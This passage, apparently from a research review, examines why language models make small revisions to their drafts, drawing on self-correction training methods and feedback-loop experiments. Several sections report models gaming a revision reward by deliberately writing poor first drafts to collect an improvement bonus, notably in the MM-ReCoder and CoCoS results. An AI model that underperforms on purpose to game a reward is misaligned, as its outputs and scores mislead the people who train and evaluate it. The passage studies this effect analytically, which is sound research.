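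Once a translation scored 0, the loop could not accept another revision, because it kept a revision only if it scored higher than the current version, and 0 is the highest possible score. It would have discarded even a completely new and correct translation from GPT-4. By the tenth round, GPT-3.5-Turbo's average score for its own translations was −0.03, so nearly all of them must have reached 0, although the human rater's average for them was −21.9.

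GPT-4 could make larger changes to the same draft. When Xu and colleagues replaced its own feedback with feedback from a program that had seen the reference translation, the first revision changed the rats to mice that were no longer diabetic, and the second gave their age as four months. The human scores rose from −11 to −2 and then −1. The feedback gave the place, type and severity of each error, but not the correct wording.

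A loop that stops when the model's critique finds no fault can fail in the same way, without any further revision. In both cases, someone who compares only the draft with the loop's final output will find little or no change and may conclude that the model edits too cautiously. If the rejected revisions are close to the draft, the model is making small edits, but if they are very different, it is rewriting freely and the scoring keeps the old text.

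## The view that training teaches models to make small edits

A model might also edit lightly because its training taught it to. Developers have two main ways to teach revision. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example texts. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own attempts, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Either method can produce a model that barely revises, even when its developers wanted substantial revisions.

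If this explanation is right, changing a model's training should change how much it revises, even when the task and the request stay the same.

### Why repeating the first answer pays

Suppose a model gets two attempts at each of 100 problems and earns one point for a right answer. The table compares three ways it could behave. The last column adds a bonus to the reward equal to twice the improvement between attempts.

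| Behaviour | Right first time | Right second time | Reward for second answer | Reward for both | Both, plus bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct real mistakes | 60 | 80 | 80 | 140 | 180 |
| Answer well, then repeat | 80 | 80 | 80 | 160 | 160 |
| Fail on purpose, then answer well | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 240 |

If only the second answer counts, all three behaviours score the same. If both answers count, answering well and then repeating the answer scores highest. Kumar and colleagues argue that a model can therefore do as well on its training problems by improving its first answers as by learning to correct them, although only learning to correct them would help it revise its answers to new problems. A bonus for improvement makes correcting an answer score higher than repeating it, but deliberately failing the first attempt can then score higher still.

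Before a model is trained to revise, repeating its draft can also score higher than changing it. On MATH, a set of competition problems, revision lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's score by 11.2 points, a loss the model could have avoided by copying every draft. When Kumar and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to reward the second answer, both attempts improved but the gap between them did not, and before long the model rarely changed its answer, which they call "behaviour collapse".

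### What models learn from examples of correction

Kumar and colleagues first tried supervised fine-tuning, in two versions. In STaR, the model revises its own answers, and the training data keeps only the cases where a wrong answer became right. Pair-SFT joins a wrong answer to a separately written right answer to the same problem, as if the second were a revision of the first. They also ran each version with extra examples in which both answers were right, to discourage the model from spoiling good drafts. These are the results on 500 test problems, with SCoRe, their own method, in the last row:

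| Training | Right first | Right after revision | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR, with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT, with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

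After Pair-SFT with the extra examples, the model's revisions never changed whether an answer was correct. The edit distance ratios also show that the untrained model sometimes made large edits, while the fine-tuned models often made none.

The plain STaR model doesn't fit this view neatly. Kumar and colleagues describe its edits as overly conservative, yet its revisions turned right answers wrong or wrong answers right on 25.0% of the problems, compared with 20.4% for the untrained model. A small edit can evidently change the answer, so a model that learns to make small edits doesn't necessarily learn to keep its answers.

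Another cause of the poor revision was that Pair-SFT had learned to fix mistakes it no longer made. As training went on, it got better at correcting a stored set of the original model's answers and worse at correcting its own new ones.

In other cases, the training data deliberately teaches copying. In *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback*, Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 and Llama 3 models to remove factual errors from summaries. They trained one comparison system on equal numbers of accurate and inaccurate summaries. The target was GPT-4's correction if the summary was inaccurate and an exact copy if it was accurate. A separate critic learned to write either GPT-4's feedback or "no error".

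GPT-4 then gave the revised summary the same score as the original in 97% to 100% of cases, compared with about 74% when GPT-4 did the criticising and revising. On one of the two test sets, only 24% of the original summaries were accurate, so most needed changes. The scores stayed the same largely because the critic missed errors. It reported no error in 99% of the cases where human annotators had explained one, and a reviser trained to copy accurate text would then be expected to copy the summary.

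Wadhwa and colleagues avoided this by having a separate program detect the faulty sentences, and by training the critic and reviser only on summaries with errors. The critic found the same error as the annotators 58% of the time. In 50 examples the researchers checked by hand, the Llama 3 reviser carried out 96% of the feedback points and the Llama 2 reviser 69%. The researchers instructed all the revisers to make minimal edits, so small edits were the goal here.

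### SCoRe and the reward for improvement

SCoRe, short for Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning, tries to make repetition less attractive in two stages. The first stage rewards only the revision and penalises any change in how the model writes its drafts:

reward = r_revision − β · KL(drafts now ‖ drafts of the original model)

Here r_revision is 1 for a right revision and 0 for a wrong one. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities for possible drafts have moved from the original model's, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A heavy penalty keeps the drafts nearly fixed, so the model has to raise its score by revising better.

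The second stage trains both attempts together, with a lighter penalty on each, and adds a bonus to the reward for the revision:

bonus = α · (r_revision − r_draft)

Correcting a wrong answer adds α to the reward, and spoiling a right answer subtracts α from it. Kumar and colleagues recommend a value above 1. In the example with 100 problems, α was 2. If it were exactly 1, all three behaviours would tie again at 160. That example adds up the reward over both attempts, but SCoRe calculates it separately for each attempt, so a deliberately wrong draft should not get any credit for the later improvement.

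SCoRe changed the effect of revision on MATH from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4. Of the 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. So SCoRe avoided complete collapse, but in mathematics it mostly taught the model when to leave an answer alone.

The results on code are better evidence that training taught the model to repair wrong answers. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and tested it on HumanEval, another set of programming problems. Revision raised the trained model's score from 52.4% to 64.6%, and the untrained model's from 53.7% to 56.7%. The trained model repaired 15.2% of the problems when it revised, nearly double the untrained model's 7.9%, but HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the difference is about 12 problems.

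Both stages contributed to the gain from revision on MATH. It fell from 4.4 points to 2.2 without the first stage and to 2.6 without the bonus. Each drop was about ten problems.

One of SCoRe's successful corrections would look like a near-copy of its draft if measured by edit distance. The problem was to find the remainder when (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves a remainder of 2. The draft correctly reached 4 × 6 × 8 but gave the remainder as 1. The revision repeated almost everything up to that point and only needed to replace the 8 with its remainder, 1, to get the right answer, 3.

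SCoRe hasn't worked equally well elsewhere. In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two open-weight models with SCoRe on general questions and tested them on ten tasks. Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 60.9% to 64.0%, but Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 55.9% to 48.2%.

### A small model that hardly revised

*Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (Cho, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports that SCoRe's first stage broke down completely on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The penalty on changes to the draft grew out of control, and the reward fell to zero.

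They traced the problem to how little this model revised. When its second program was wrong, the edit distance ratio was at most 0.05 in 93% of cases. For two programs of 100 tokens each, that means ten edits or fewer. The figure for Gemini 1.5 Flash was 32%. If the draft and revision are almost the same text, training that changes the revision also changes the draft, so the penalty on the draft works against the reward for the revision.

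To test this, Cho and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Qwen on pairs in which Qwen had written the first program and Gemini the second, so that the copy learned to write something different on the second attempt. SCoRe's first stage no longer broke down on this copy. The first stage also stayed stable on the ordinary model when they removed the penalty on the draft.

The view that training teaches models to make small edits does not explain the 93% figure well, because the figure comes from the pre-trained model, before any training in correction, with three examples in its prompt. Copying from the context, or an inability to find the error, would explain it more directly.

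Their own method, CoCoS, drops the special penalty on the draft and uses this reward:

R = (r_revision − r_draft) + γ · r_draft

The model learned to write worse drafts when γ was 0 and only improvement counted, and it failed to learn self-correction when γ was 1 and only the revision counted. Cho and colleagues set γ to 0.5. They also scored each program by the share of tests it passed, rather than all or nothing, so that fixing one of several faults raised the score.

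By this formula, a model still earns 1 for failing completely and then succeeding, but only 0.5 for succeeding twice. In practice the first drafts did not collapse, and after training Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 45.0% of the MBPP problems on its first attempt and 54.2% after revision. It corrected a wrong answer on 11.0% of the problems and spoiled a correct one on 1.8%. A version trained on fixed examples of one- and two-turn answers improved only from 44.2% to 44.4%. CoCoS's gains varied by model, from 2.2 points for Llama-3.2-1B to 12.2 for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B.

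### What later training did to edit size

The clearest evidence that training alone can create repetition comes from a task in which a model looks at a chart and writes code to reproduce it. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ReCoder*, showed the model the picture its code had drawn, or the error message if the code failed, and asked it to continue modifying the code. They counted how often it returned the same code at each stage of training:

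| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after | Same code returned | Score, draft | Score, revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No extra training | 10.9% | 56.2 | 57.2 |
| 160,000 charts with correct code | 81.5% | 79.1 | 78.9 |
| 7,000 examples of successful revision | 2.3% | 75.2 | 73.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.2% | 83.5 | 84.8 |

The 160,000 examples contained no revisions, so they couldn't have directly taught the model to leave a draft alone. They taught it to respond to a chart with code, and it seems to have kept doing so when the request changed. After this training, the model might have produced much the same code from scratch, so some of the 81.5% may not be due to anchoring.

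The examples of revision nearly eliminated the repetition, but the revisions worsened the average score. Teaching the model to change its code was evidently much easier than teaching it to improve the code.

Tang and colleagues then compared several ways of doing the reinforcement learning, using only a score calculated from features such as the chart's text and colours:

| Method | Score, draft | Score, revision | Same code returned | Charts improved |
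| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Train both attempts, reward the revision | 81.8 | 83.9 | 46.9% | 3.4% |
| Same, with a bonus for improvement | 66.7 | 84.3 | 0.3% | 87.5% |
| Same, with the bonus and half credit for the draft | 85.0 | 85.5 | 55.6% | 2.2% |
| Train revisions of a shared draft | 79.8 | 82.6 | 16.8% | 14.4% |
| Shared draft first, then both attempts | 83.7 | 86.0 | 21.6% | 12.1% |

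In the first row, rewarding the revision brought back much of the repetition that the examples had removed. Tang and colleagues explain that the model was still bad at revising, so changing code that already worked would lower its expected reward. The model in the second row deliberately wrote very poor drafts to collect the bonus. Its 0.3% repetition rate and 87.5% improvement rate, taken alone, would wrongly suggest that it was an excellent reviser.

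Sharing the draft removes this opportunity. The method generates one draft for each chart, then several revisions of it, and compares those revisions only with each other. The draft's quality can't give any of them an advantage, so the model has to earn its reward by revising. But when a second stage trained both attempts with the bonus and half credit for the draft, repetition rose to 81.1%.

Other methods give the model no reward for repeating an answer it has been told is wrong. *ScRPO* (2025) trains the model on problems it has already got wrong and tells it that it failed them. In *Learning to Correct* (2026), a checker reports each failed attempt before the model tries again. *Features as Rewards* (2026) also guards against cosmetic edits by giving insubstantial corrections a reward of zero.

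Training can also teach models to make wider edits. It taught GPT-OSS-20B, for example, to start over after rejecting a draft. In *Toward Executable Multi-framework Front-end Code Generation with Self-Correction* (2026), a model repairing website code could either patch one place or repair a group of related places. When local patches had stopped reducing the errors, a version trained only on stored examples chose each option about equally often. After reinforcement learning, the model clearly favoured the wider repair.

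Some developers discourage unnecessary changes. Han and colleagues trained models to revise an answer while still writing it. A revision that clearly improved on the model's usual answers earned 1 point, a harmful one lost 1, and one that made little difference lost 0.5. If not revising scores 0, a revision that carries no risk of harm is worth attempting only when its chance of a clear improvement is above one in three. Another model compared 300 answers before and after revision and scored nearly 80% of them above 0.9 out of 1 for consistency of meaning.

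A model that is unable to correct its errors can look as if it has learned to be cautious. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gave models their own wrong solutions to mathematics problems and asked for corrections in Korean. Reinforcement learning did not produce self-correction in models that reasoned poorly in Korean.

### How far this applies to frontier models

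Developers rarely publish how they train their most capable models to revise. Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind used Gemini models, but their research experiment doesn't show that any product was trained this way. Most of the other evidence comes from open-weight models with 1 billion to 9 billion parameters.

Some results from larger models count against a general habit of small edits. In *RefineBench*, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro barely improved their drafts without guidance, but repaired most of them when told which requirements they had missed. These results could still fit a narrower habit, because the reward argument predicts repetition mainly when the model is uncertain whether its draft is wrong.

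Models can also give in too easily when challenged. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) confronted models with other models' answers. When the model was right and its challenger wrong, Qwen3-8B ended on the right answer 53.3% of the time and Gemma-2 9B only 25.1%. When the challenger was right and the model wrong, the figures were 84.1% and 93.2%. Training these models with SCoRe improved their first answers but hardly changed how often they gave up right ones under challenge. A reward that equally penalised abandoning a right answer and refusing a valid correction worked better.

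Comparing versions of a model from before and after each stage of training, as Tang and colleagues did, would show whether a frontier model learned to edit cautiously. Outside researchers usually can't do this because companies seldom release the intermediate versions.

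## Whether revisions follow a critique that is correct and specific

If a fault remains in a draft after a correct and specific critique, the reason can't be that the model lacked an error signal. The model may have ignored the critique, applied only part of it, or tried to apply it and failed. Checking only whether the final answer is right can't distinguish these cases.

### Ten attempts with feedback from a writer who knows the answer

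Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, tried to give models the best possible feedback without revealing the answer. A solver model answers a question. If the answer is wrong, the solver receives feedback and tries again, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them in its context. This repeats until the solver answers correctly or has made ten attempts. The solvers were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 with and without extended thinking.

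The feedback had three levels. The lowest said only that the solver's answer was incorrect. The middle level added an explanation of the error written by the solver's own model, and the highest used an explanation from a strong outside model such as GPT-4.1 mini. Both models saw the correct answer and, where the test supplied one, a full worked solution. So even the middle level isn't self-critique in the usual sense, because the model had information it lacked when it wrote the draft.

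The writers had instructions not to reveal the answer, and a filter replaced any mention of it with "[masked]". For multiple-choice questions, the filter masked every form of the correct letter, and for trivia, it masked every listed name for the answer.

The nine tasks were two sets of mathematics problems (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), two of trivia (TriviaQA and PopQA), three multiple-choice tests (MMLU, MMLU Pro and GPQA), and multiplication of five-digit numbers in base 10 and base 16. In base 10, the filter also hid the partial products so that the solver couldn't get the answer just by adding them up. In base 16, which is harder, it hid only the final sum.

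Jiang and colleagues compared each solver's final score with a target accuracy, the score it would have reached by making full use of the feedback. Suppose a solver ends with 70% of its answers right, and two thirds of its errors came despite sound feedback. Its target accuracy is 90%, and the last 10 points are due to bad feedback or flawed questions. On AIME, the best models finished 15% to 25% below target.

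They also sorted the errors that the two versions of Claude 3.7 still made after ten rounds. The table gives the percentages they attributed to resistance and to poor feedback. The rest, at most 7.4%, had other causes, such as an ambiguous question.

| Test | Claude 3.7: resistance | Claude 3.7: poor feedback | With thinking: resistance | With thinking: poor feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
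| MMLU Pro | 64.6 | 28.0 | 62.8 | 30.8 |
| GPQA | 100 | 0 | 85.7 | 14.3 |
| TriviaQA | 72.4 | 25.0 | 71.7 | 28.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The figures for AIME and GPQA are probably based on very few errors. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, and 85.7% and 14.3% are the percentages for six errors and one error out of seven.

### What counted as resistance

Another model, o4-mini, categorized each failed run after reading its first five rounds and the reference solution. Two people labelled 50 errors from each task by the same scheme, and o4-mini's labels agreed with theirs 96% of the time.

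That agreement shows that o4-mini applied the scheme as people would, but the scheme is loose. Its category for resistance covers any solver that fails to incorporate the feedback properly, whether it ignores the feedback or tries to use it and gets the algebra wrong. The prompt also offered the verdict "too complicated", but the published table doesn't show it separately, and a transcript is poor evidence of what a solver can do.

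One of the published examples is weak evidence of resistance to feedback. Llama 4 Scout was asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, better known as the Green Revolution, and chose wheat, citing Norman Borlaug's work. The feedback was that Scout had settled on one crop without fully considering which came first. It included a suggestion to review the historical timeline but no facts about any crop. Scout chose wheat again, with some justification, since most histories start with Borlaug's wheat in Mexico.

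A geometry problem is more convincing. A point is chosen at random inside a rectangle with centre O, and the question is how likely the point is to be closer to O than to any corner. Scout claimed that the points closer to O form a rectangle with sides half as long, which gives 1/4. The feedback explained that the boundaries are generally slanted lines, and that the answer of one quarter was therefore wrong. (The right answer is 1/2. Cut the rectangle into quarters, and in each of them the boundary splits the area evenly between O and the corner.)

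When asked whether it had changed its view, Scout said yes and correctly restated the point about slanted lines. On its next attempt, it described the region as a square whose side is half the shorter side of the rectangle, and again answered 1/4. But in a 2 by 1 rectangle, such a square would cover 1/8 of the area, not 1/4. Scout had kept its answer after abandoning the reasoning that produced it. It may not have been able to work out the true region, but that doesn't explain why it gave the same number again.

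### Separating stubbornness from inability

The multiple-choice tests make it easier to check whether a solver uses feedback, because ruling out a rejected option takes no knowledge of the subject. GPQA questions have four options, so even a solver that was guessing would reach the right one by its fourth attempt if it never repeated a rejected option. If a question remains unsolved after ten attempts, the solver must have repeated a wrong option or failed to give a readable answer. The same is true of MMLU Pro, whose questions have up to ten options. A solver might still repeat an option because it treats the feedback as unreliable, which could be reasonable in the wheat example.

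Knowing what the solver could do alone helps interpret the other failures. Jiang and colleagues had Llama 3.3 answer each question 100 times without feedback, grouped the questions by how often it was right, and reported its accuracy in each group before and after the feedback loop. The table shows the questions it got right in less than about 10% of those attempts. The last column is the share of all its final failures that fell in this group, calculated from the group sizes and scores.

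| Test | Questions rarely solved alone | Right at first | Right after feedback | Share of final failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA | 58 of 198 | 3.4% | 81.0% | 61% |
| TriviaQA | 122 of 799 | 4.1% | 75.4% | 86% |
| MMLU Pro | 257 of 1,189 | 8.6% | 69.6% | 76% |
| Five-digit multiplication | 360 of 450 | 5.0% | 73.1% | 90% |

With feedback, the model solved most of the questions it could hardly ever answer by itself, which is hard to reconcile with a general resistance to feedback. Most of the questions it still failed were also in this group, so inability is a plausible reason for those failures.

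The questions that Llama 3.3 could usually answer are better evidence about anchoring. Across GPQA and MMLU Pro, its first attempt in the loop was wrong on 67 questions that the model solved at least half the time alone. Eight were still wrong at the end. Nine fresh attempts at such a question would all fail at most once in 512 cases, so re-solving would probably leave none of the 67 wrong. Eight is a small number, and misleading feedback may explain some of these failures. But on these questions the model did worse with its old answers and an informed critic than it should have done by starting again.

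The loop also inflates the share of errors that look like resistance. Suppose a model starts with 100 wrong answers. It can repair 70 of them, each with an 80% chance per round, and cannot repair the other 30. After one round, 14 of the repairable errors and all 30 of the others remain. After three rounds, almost all the remaining errors are ones it cannot repair. Anyone who sorts only the errors left at the end will classify nearly all of them as failures to respond to feedback, even though the model used feedback well whenever it could. The table's 62.8% to 100% for Claude 3.7 is a share of the errors left at the end, so it doesn't measure how often Claude followed feedback during the loop.

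### Confidence, familiarity and difficulty

Jiang and colleagues looked for properties of a question that would predict resistance. They first measured confidence by the average probability the model gave to the tokens of its first answer:

confidence = exp( (1/T) · Σₜ log p(token t | earlier tokens, question) )

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer. On five-digit multiplication, this measure predicted neither the final accuracy of the two Llama 4 models nor how much they improved. On GPQA, Scout improved most at moderate confidence, and on TriviaQA its gains varied with no clear pattern.

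Another measure of confidence did predict resistance. Semantic entropy comes from sampling several answers to the same question and grouping those that mean the same thing. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, then

entropy = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Semantic entropy measures how consistently a model reaches the same conclusion. Ten identical answers give an entropy of 0, and an even split between two answers gives 0.69. Jiang and colleagues report that models held on to their answers most when entropy was low. The two results are compatible because most tokens in a worked solution are routine, so their average probability is a poor indicator of whether the model would reach the same conclusion again.

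The finding is weaker evidence for anchoring than it may seem. When entropy is low, fresh attempts would also agree with the draft, so some of the resistance would appear even if the model solved the problem again from scratch.

Llama 3.3 did not consistently resist correction more on questions about familiar subjects, as measured by the Wikipedia page views recorded in PopQA. Longer problems did not increase resistance either. Scout initially got 2.2% of five-digit multiplication problems right and 0.9% of six-digit ones, yet it improved more on the six-digit problems.

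The last test was whether different models fail on the same questions. On GPQA, at least one of the three Llama models failed on 29 questions, but all three failed on only two. Jiang and colleagues concluded that the failures are mostly peculiar to each model. But failures were rare, so the counts allow another reading. The three models had 37 failures between them. If these were scattered at random over the 198 questions, there would be about two cases of a pair of models failing on the same question, and there were ten. So some GPQA questions were harder for every model to correct, which again suggests inability as one cause. On multiplication, the overlap was close to chance.

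### Throwing away repeated answers

If a model keeps repeating answers already judged wrong, a program can discard them. Jiang and colleagues first tried to make the answers of the two Llama 4 models more varied by raising the temperature by 0.15 each round. This did little, because most of the new answers were also wrong. They then kept raising the temperature but also had the model produce 25 answers each round, removed any it had already given, and picked at random from the rest. If none were left, they picked one of the 25.

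The filter raised scores on both multiple-choice and open questions, but scores on every task stayed below their targets. On multiple-choice tests, some of the gain must come from elimination, because discarding an option improves the odds for those that remain. The gain on open questions is better evidence that repetition had been lowering the models' scores.

The unsolved questions show how narrow a model's answers can be. A four-option question has only three wrong options, so at least seven of ten failed attempts were repeats. With the filter in place, the model repeats an option only when all 25 answers name options it has already tried. Such a model would seldom find the right option, however many answers it sampled.

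### How newer models handled each point of the feedback

Yen and colleagues examined single revisions instead of final errors, and used newer models. Claude Opus 5.5 split the feedback on each failed attempt into separate requests, set aside the invalid ones, and judged whether the next attempt met each remaining request. It didn't see which model had written the attempts or whether they had passed. Of 842 revisions, 22% met none of the requests, 34% met at least one fully or in part but not all, and 44% met them all.

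No person labelled these revisions, and some of the revising models were versions of Claude. When Claude Sonnet labelled 165 of the revisions independently, it gave 80% the same label. The figures also give more weight to hard tasks, because a model contributes one revision if it succeeds on its second attempt but four if it fails five times. The share of tasks on which models disregard feedback is therefore probably below 22%.

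Even so, resistance is far lower here than in the Claude 3.7 table, where it is nearly total. The main reason is that these figures cover all revisions, not just the errors that survived to the end. Scoring revisions only as right or wrong would count many in the middle group as failures to respond, although the model had acted on part of the feedback.

Differences between models were largest in programming. The table shows the share of 40 HumanEval Pro problems that each model solved within five attempts. In these problems, one function builds on another. The first column shows the share of revised programs that exactly matched the previous attempt, averaged over HumanEval Pro and a similar test.

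| Model | Identical programs | Five fresh attempts | Told only that it failed | Shown failed tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 35.8% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 25.0% | 33.3% | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 6% | 34.2% | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 48% | 32.5% | 32.5% | 45.8% |

Without feedback, the four models performed about equally well. Gemini 3 Flash was the weakest, yet it solved nearly twice as many problems as Qwen3 Coder Flash once both could see the failed tests. A lack of general programming skill therefore doesn't explain why Qwen used the test results so poorly, although tracing an error report to its cause may be a separate skill. All four models ran at a temperature of 0.7, and short programs can match by chance. Yen and colleagues don't report how often independent attempts match, so some of the 48% may be chance rather than anchoring.

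In one case, applying the feedback took almost no skill. The task was to detect when any of several bank accounts falls below zero. Because of a mistake in the prompt, the tests called a function by a name that the prompt never mentioned, but the feedback showed it. Sonnet 4.6 renamed its function and passed on the second attempt. Qwen submitted the same program three times. On its fourth attempt, it noted the mismatch, attributed it to a copying error in the task, and kept the old name. Its fifth attempt was identical to its first. Qwen had some reason to keep the old name, since the prompt gave it, but a programmer who had seen the same test fail four times would have tried the new one.

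A model can also change a good deal of its text without fixing the fault. In one task, GPT-5.2 played a side-hustle adviser with instructions to decline questions on other subjects. It answered a user who asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant, and received feedback that it should have declined. In every revision, it still argued that painting matters and changed only the side hustle it recommended, from live painting at events to pet portraits to commissions. All five attempts failed for the same reason. Gemini 3 Flash received the same kind of feedback on this task, added the refusal on its third attempt and passed on its fourth.

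GPT-5.2 can clearly write a refusal, so inability does not explain why it didn't write one here. It may have treated a question about painting as close enough to its subject.

### What the critic has to know

In the tests above, the feedback drew on the criteria used for grading. Yen and colleagues measured how much that matters on questions that require specialist knowledge, each graded against a list of criteria. They took the criteria that a model's first attempt failed and counted how many its best later attempt met. They pooled the results from five models: Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.6 Max.

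| What the model received before trying again | Failed criteria repaired |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing, not even its earlier answer | 36.5% |
| Earlier answers and the news that they had failed | 34.4% |
| A critique by a model that hadn't seen the criteria | 36.8% |
| A critique by a model that had seen them | 73.8% |

The first row is a re-solving baseline. On average, a critique from a model that didn't know the criteria led to no more repairs than a fresh attempt, and for Opus 4.7 it led to fewer (26.0%, compared with 37.2%). Informed critiques doubled the repair rate for every model, to between 69.8% and 77.1%. This strongly supports the view that models mostly lack an error signal. It also means that when an ordinary critique changes nothing, the problem is as likely to be in the critique as in the reviser.

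About a quarter of the failed criteria remained unmet even with the informed critiques. For three of the five models, though, the critiques were probing questions rather than instructions, so a model could fail to make a correction because it missed the point of a question, not because it resisted the critique.

Repairing 73.8% of the criteria still left most tasks unsolved, because an answer had to meet every criterion to pass. If an answer fails four criteria and a model has a 73.8% chance of repairing each one, the model repairs all four about 30% of the time (0.738⁴). The five models solved between 27% and 50% of these tasks within five attempts.

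Some revisions also fixed one problem but introduced another. GPT-5.2 had to review a podcast for ethical problems under 18 requirements, and wrote its own critiques with the requirements in view. Its first four attempts failed four, three, two and one of the requirements, respectively. The fifth met the last unmet requirement but broke one that the fourth had met, because it rewrote a passage that the rules said to leave alone and escalate. If an attempt passes only when it meets every requirement, all five failed, although the model acted on the feedback throughout.

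### Adding what is missing and replacing what is wrong

These results seem to clash with *RefineBench*, where the best models passed more than 90% of problems once they knew which checklist items they had missed. The content of the feedback explains part of the difference. A checklist item often states what a good answer must include, so the model can add it. Jiang and colleagues masked that information, so their solvers learned where they had gone wrong but still had to find the right answer themselves.

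Whether a revision follows the critique also depends on the kind of change required. A model that tends to copy its draft can easily add a missing item in a new sentence and leave the rest unchanged. To replace a line of reasoning, the model has to contradict the text in its context and carry the consequences through to the end. Yen and colleagues report both kinds of result. On a test of following complicated instructions, where the feedback gave a verdict on each requirement, seven models solved 93% to 100% of tasks within five attempts. In the side-hustle task, which came from the same test, GPT-5.2 would have had to give up its whole argument. In the netball case, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to replace one reason with another.

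This distinction doesn't explain every result. Renaming a function is a small replacement, but Qwen didn't make it. *RefineBench* also includes many mathematics problems, where repairing an answer often means redoing the derivation, and Claude Opus 4.1 still passed nearly all of them. Comparing the two factors would require an experiment that uses the same faulty drafts and separately varies whether the feedback supplies the right content and whether the repair adds to the draft or replaces what it says.

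A correct critique can also fail because the faulty draft remains in the model's context. In *Contextual Drag*, models told that a draft's answer was wrong usually still did worse than models that never saw the draft. In the results above, the models that received feedback also saw their earlier attempts. Giving the same critique to a fresh copy of the model, without those attempts, would help show whether the model was unable to use the critique or was hindered by its own draft.

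## What changes when the draft is withheld, replaced or cleaned

If the text of a draft limits how well a model revises it, removing the text should help. But a fresh attempt also removes the instruction to review, so Ning and colleagues measured the effects of the text and the instruction separately.

### Splitting the gain from a second model

They had one model write a draft and a second model revise it, and compared accuracy in four conditions:

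- x₁: the first model answers the question.
- x₂: the second model receives the question and this draft, with an instruction to find errors and give a better answer.
- x₃: the second model answers the question directly, with no draft and no mention of reviewing.
- x₄: the second model receives the same review instruction as in x₂, but with an empty placeholder where the draft would be.

The gain from revision is then a sum of three parts:

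x₂ − x₁ = (x₃ − x₁) + (x₄ − x₃) + (x₂ − x₄)

The first part, re-solving, is how much better the second model does on its own. The scaffold effect, x₄ − x₃, comes from the review instruction and the placeholder. The content effect, x₂ − x₄, comes from the draft's content and is negative if that content makes the result worse.

For programming problems, the placeholder was a short program that did nothing. For multiple-choice questions, it consisted of two vague reasons and an answer letter chosen without regard to the question. The letter is right about a quarter of the time on a four-option question, so that placeholder isn't completely empty.

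Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote drafts for GPT-5-mini, and GPT-4o-mini wrote drafts for Gemini 3 Flash. No model revised its own work, and the prompts didn't say who had written the draft, so self-preference plays no part in the results. The tests were GPQA, 451 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very hard questions from many fields) and 1,054 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench. These are the accuracies in percent, with the content effect in points:

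| Reviser and test | Draft (x₁) | Revision (x₂) | No draft (x₃) | Placeholder (x₄) | Content effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini, GPQA | 61.6 | 79.3 | 76.3 | 74.7 | +4.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, GPQA | 33.3 | 87.4 | 89.9 | 90.4 | −3.0 |
| GPT-5-mini, Humanity's Last Exam | 12.6 | 20.2 | 17.5 | 18.4 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Humanity's Last Exam | 11.3 | 37.5 | 41.7 | 39.9 | −2.4 |
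| GPT-5-mini, LiveCodeBench | 50.6 | 83.9 | 61.1 | 87.0 | −3.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, LiveCodeBench | 28.5 | 78.1 | 43.1 | 86.0 | −7.9 |

When GPT-5-mini revised programs for LiveCodeBench, accuracy rose by 33.3 points, from 50.6 to 83.9. Re-solving accounts for a gain of 10.5 points (61.1 − 50.6) and the scaffold for a gain of 25.9 (87.0 − 61.1). The draft's content lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, from 87.0 with the do-nothing program in the draft's place to 83.9 with the draft itself.

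On the multiple-choice tests, none of the four content effects was statistically significant. Most of the gain came from the second model being better at the questions. Gemini 3 Flash scored slightly higher on both tests when it answered the questions directly than when it revised GPT-4o-mini's answers, so the extra drafting step did not improve accuracy.

### Wrong drafts did the damage

These averages combine results for right and wrong drafts. Ning and colleagues also report how often each combination of outcomes occurred across the four conditions, and readers can use those counts to separate the results for right drafts from those for wrong ones.

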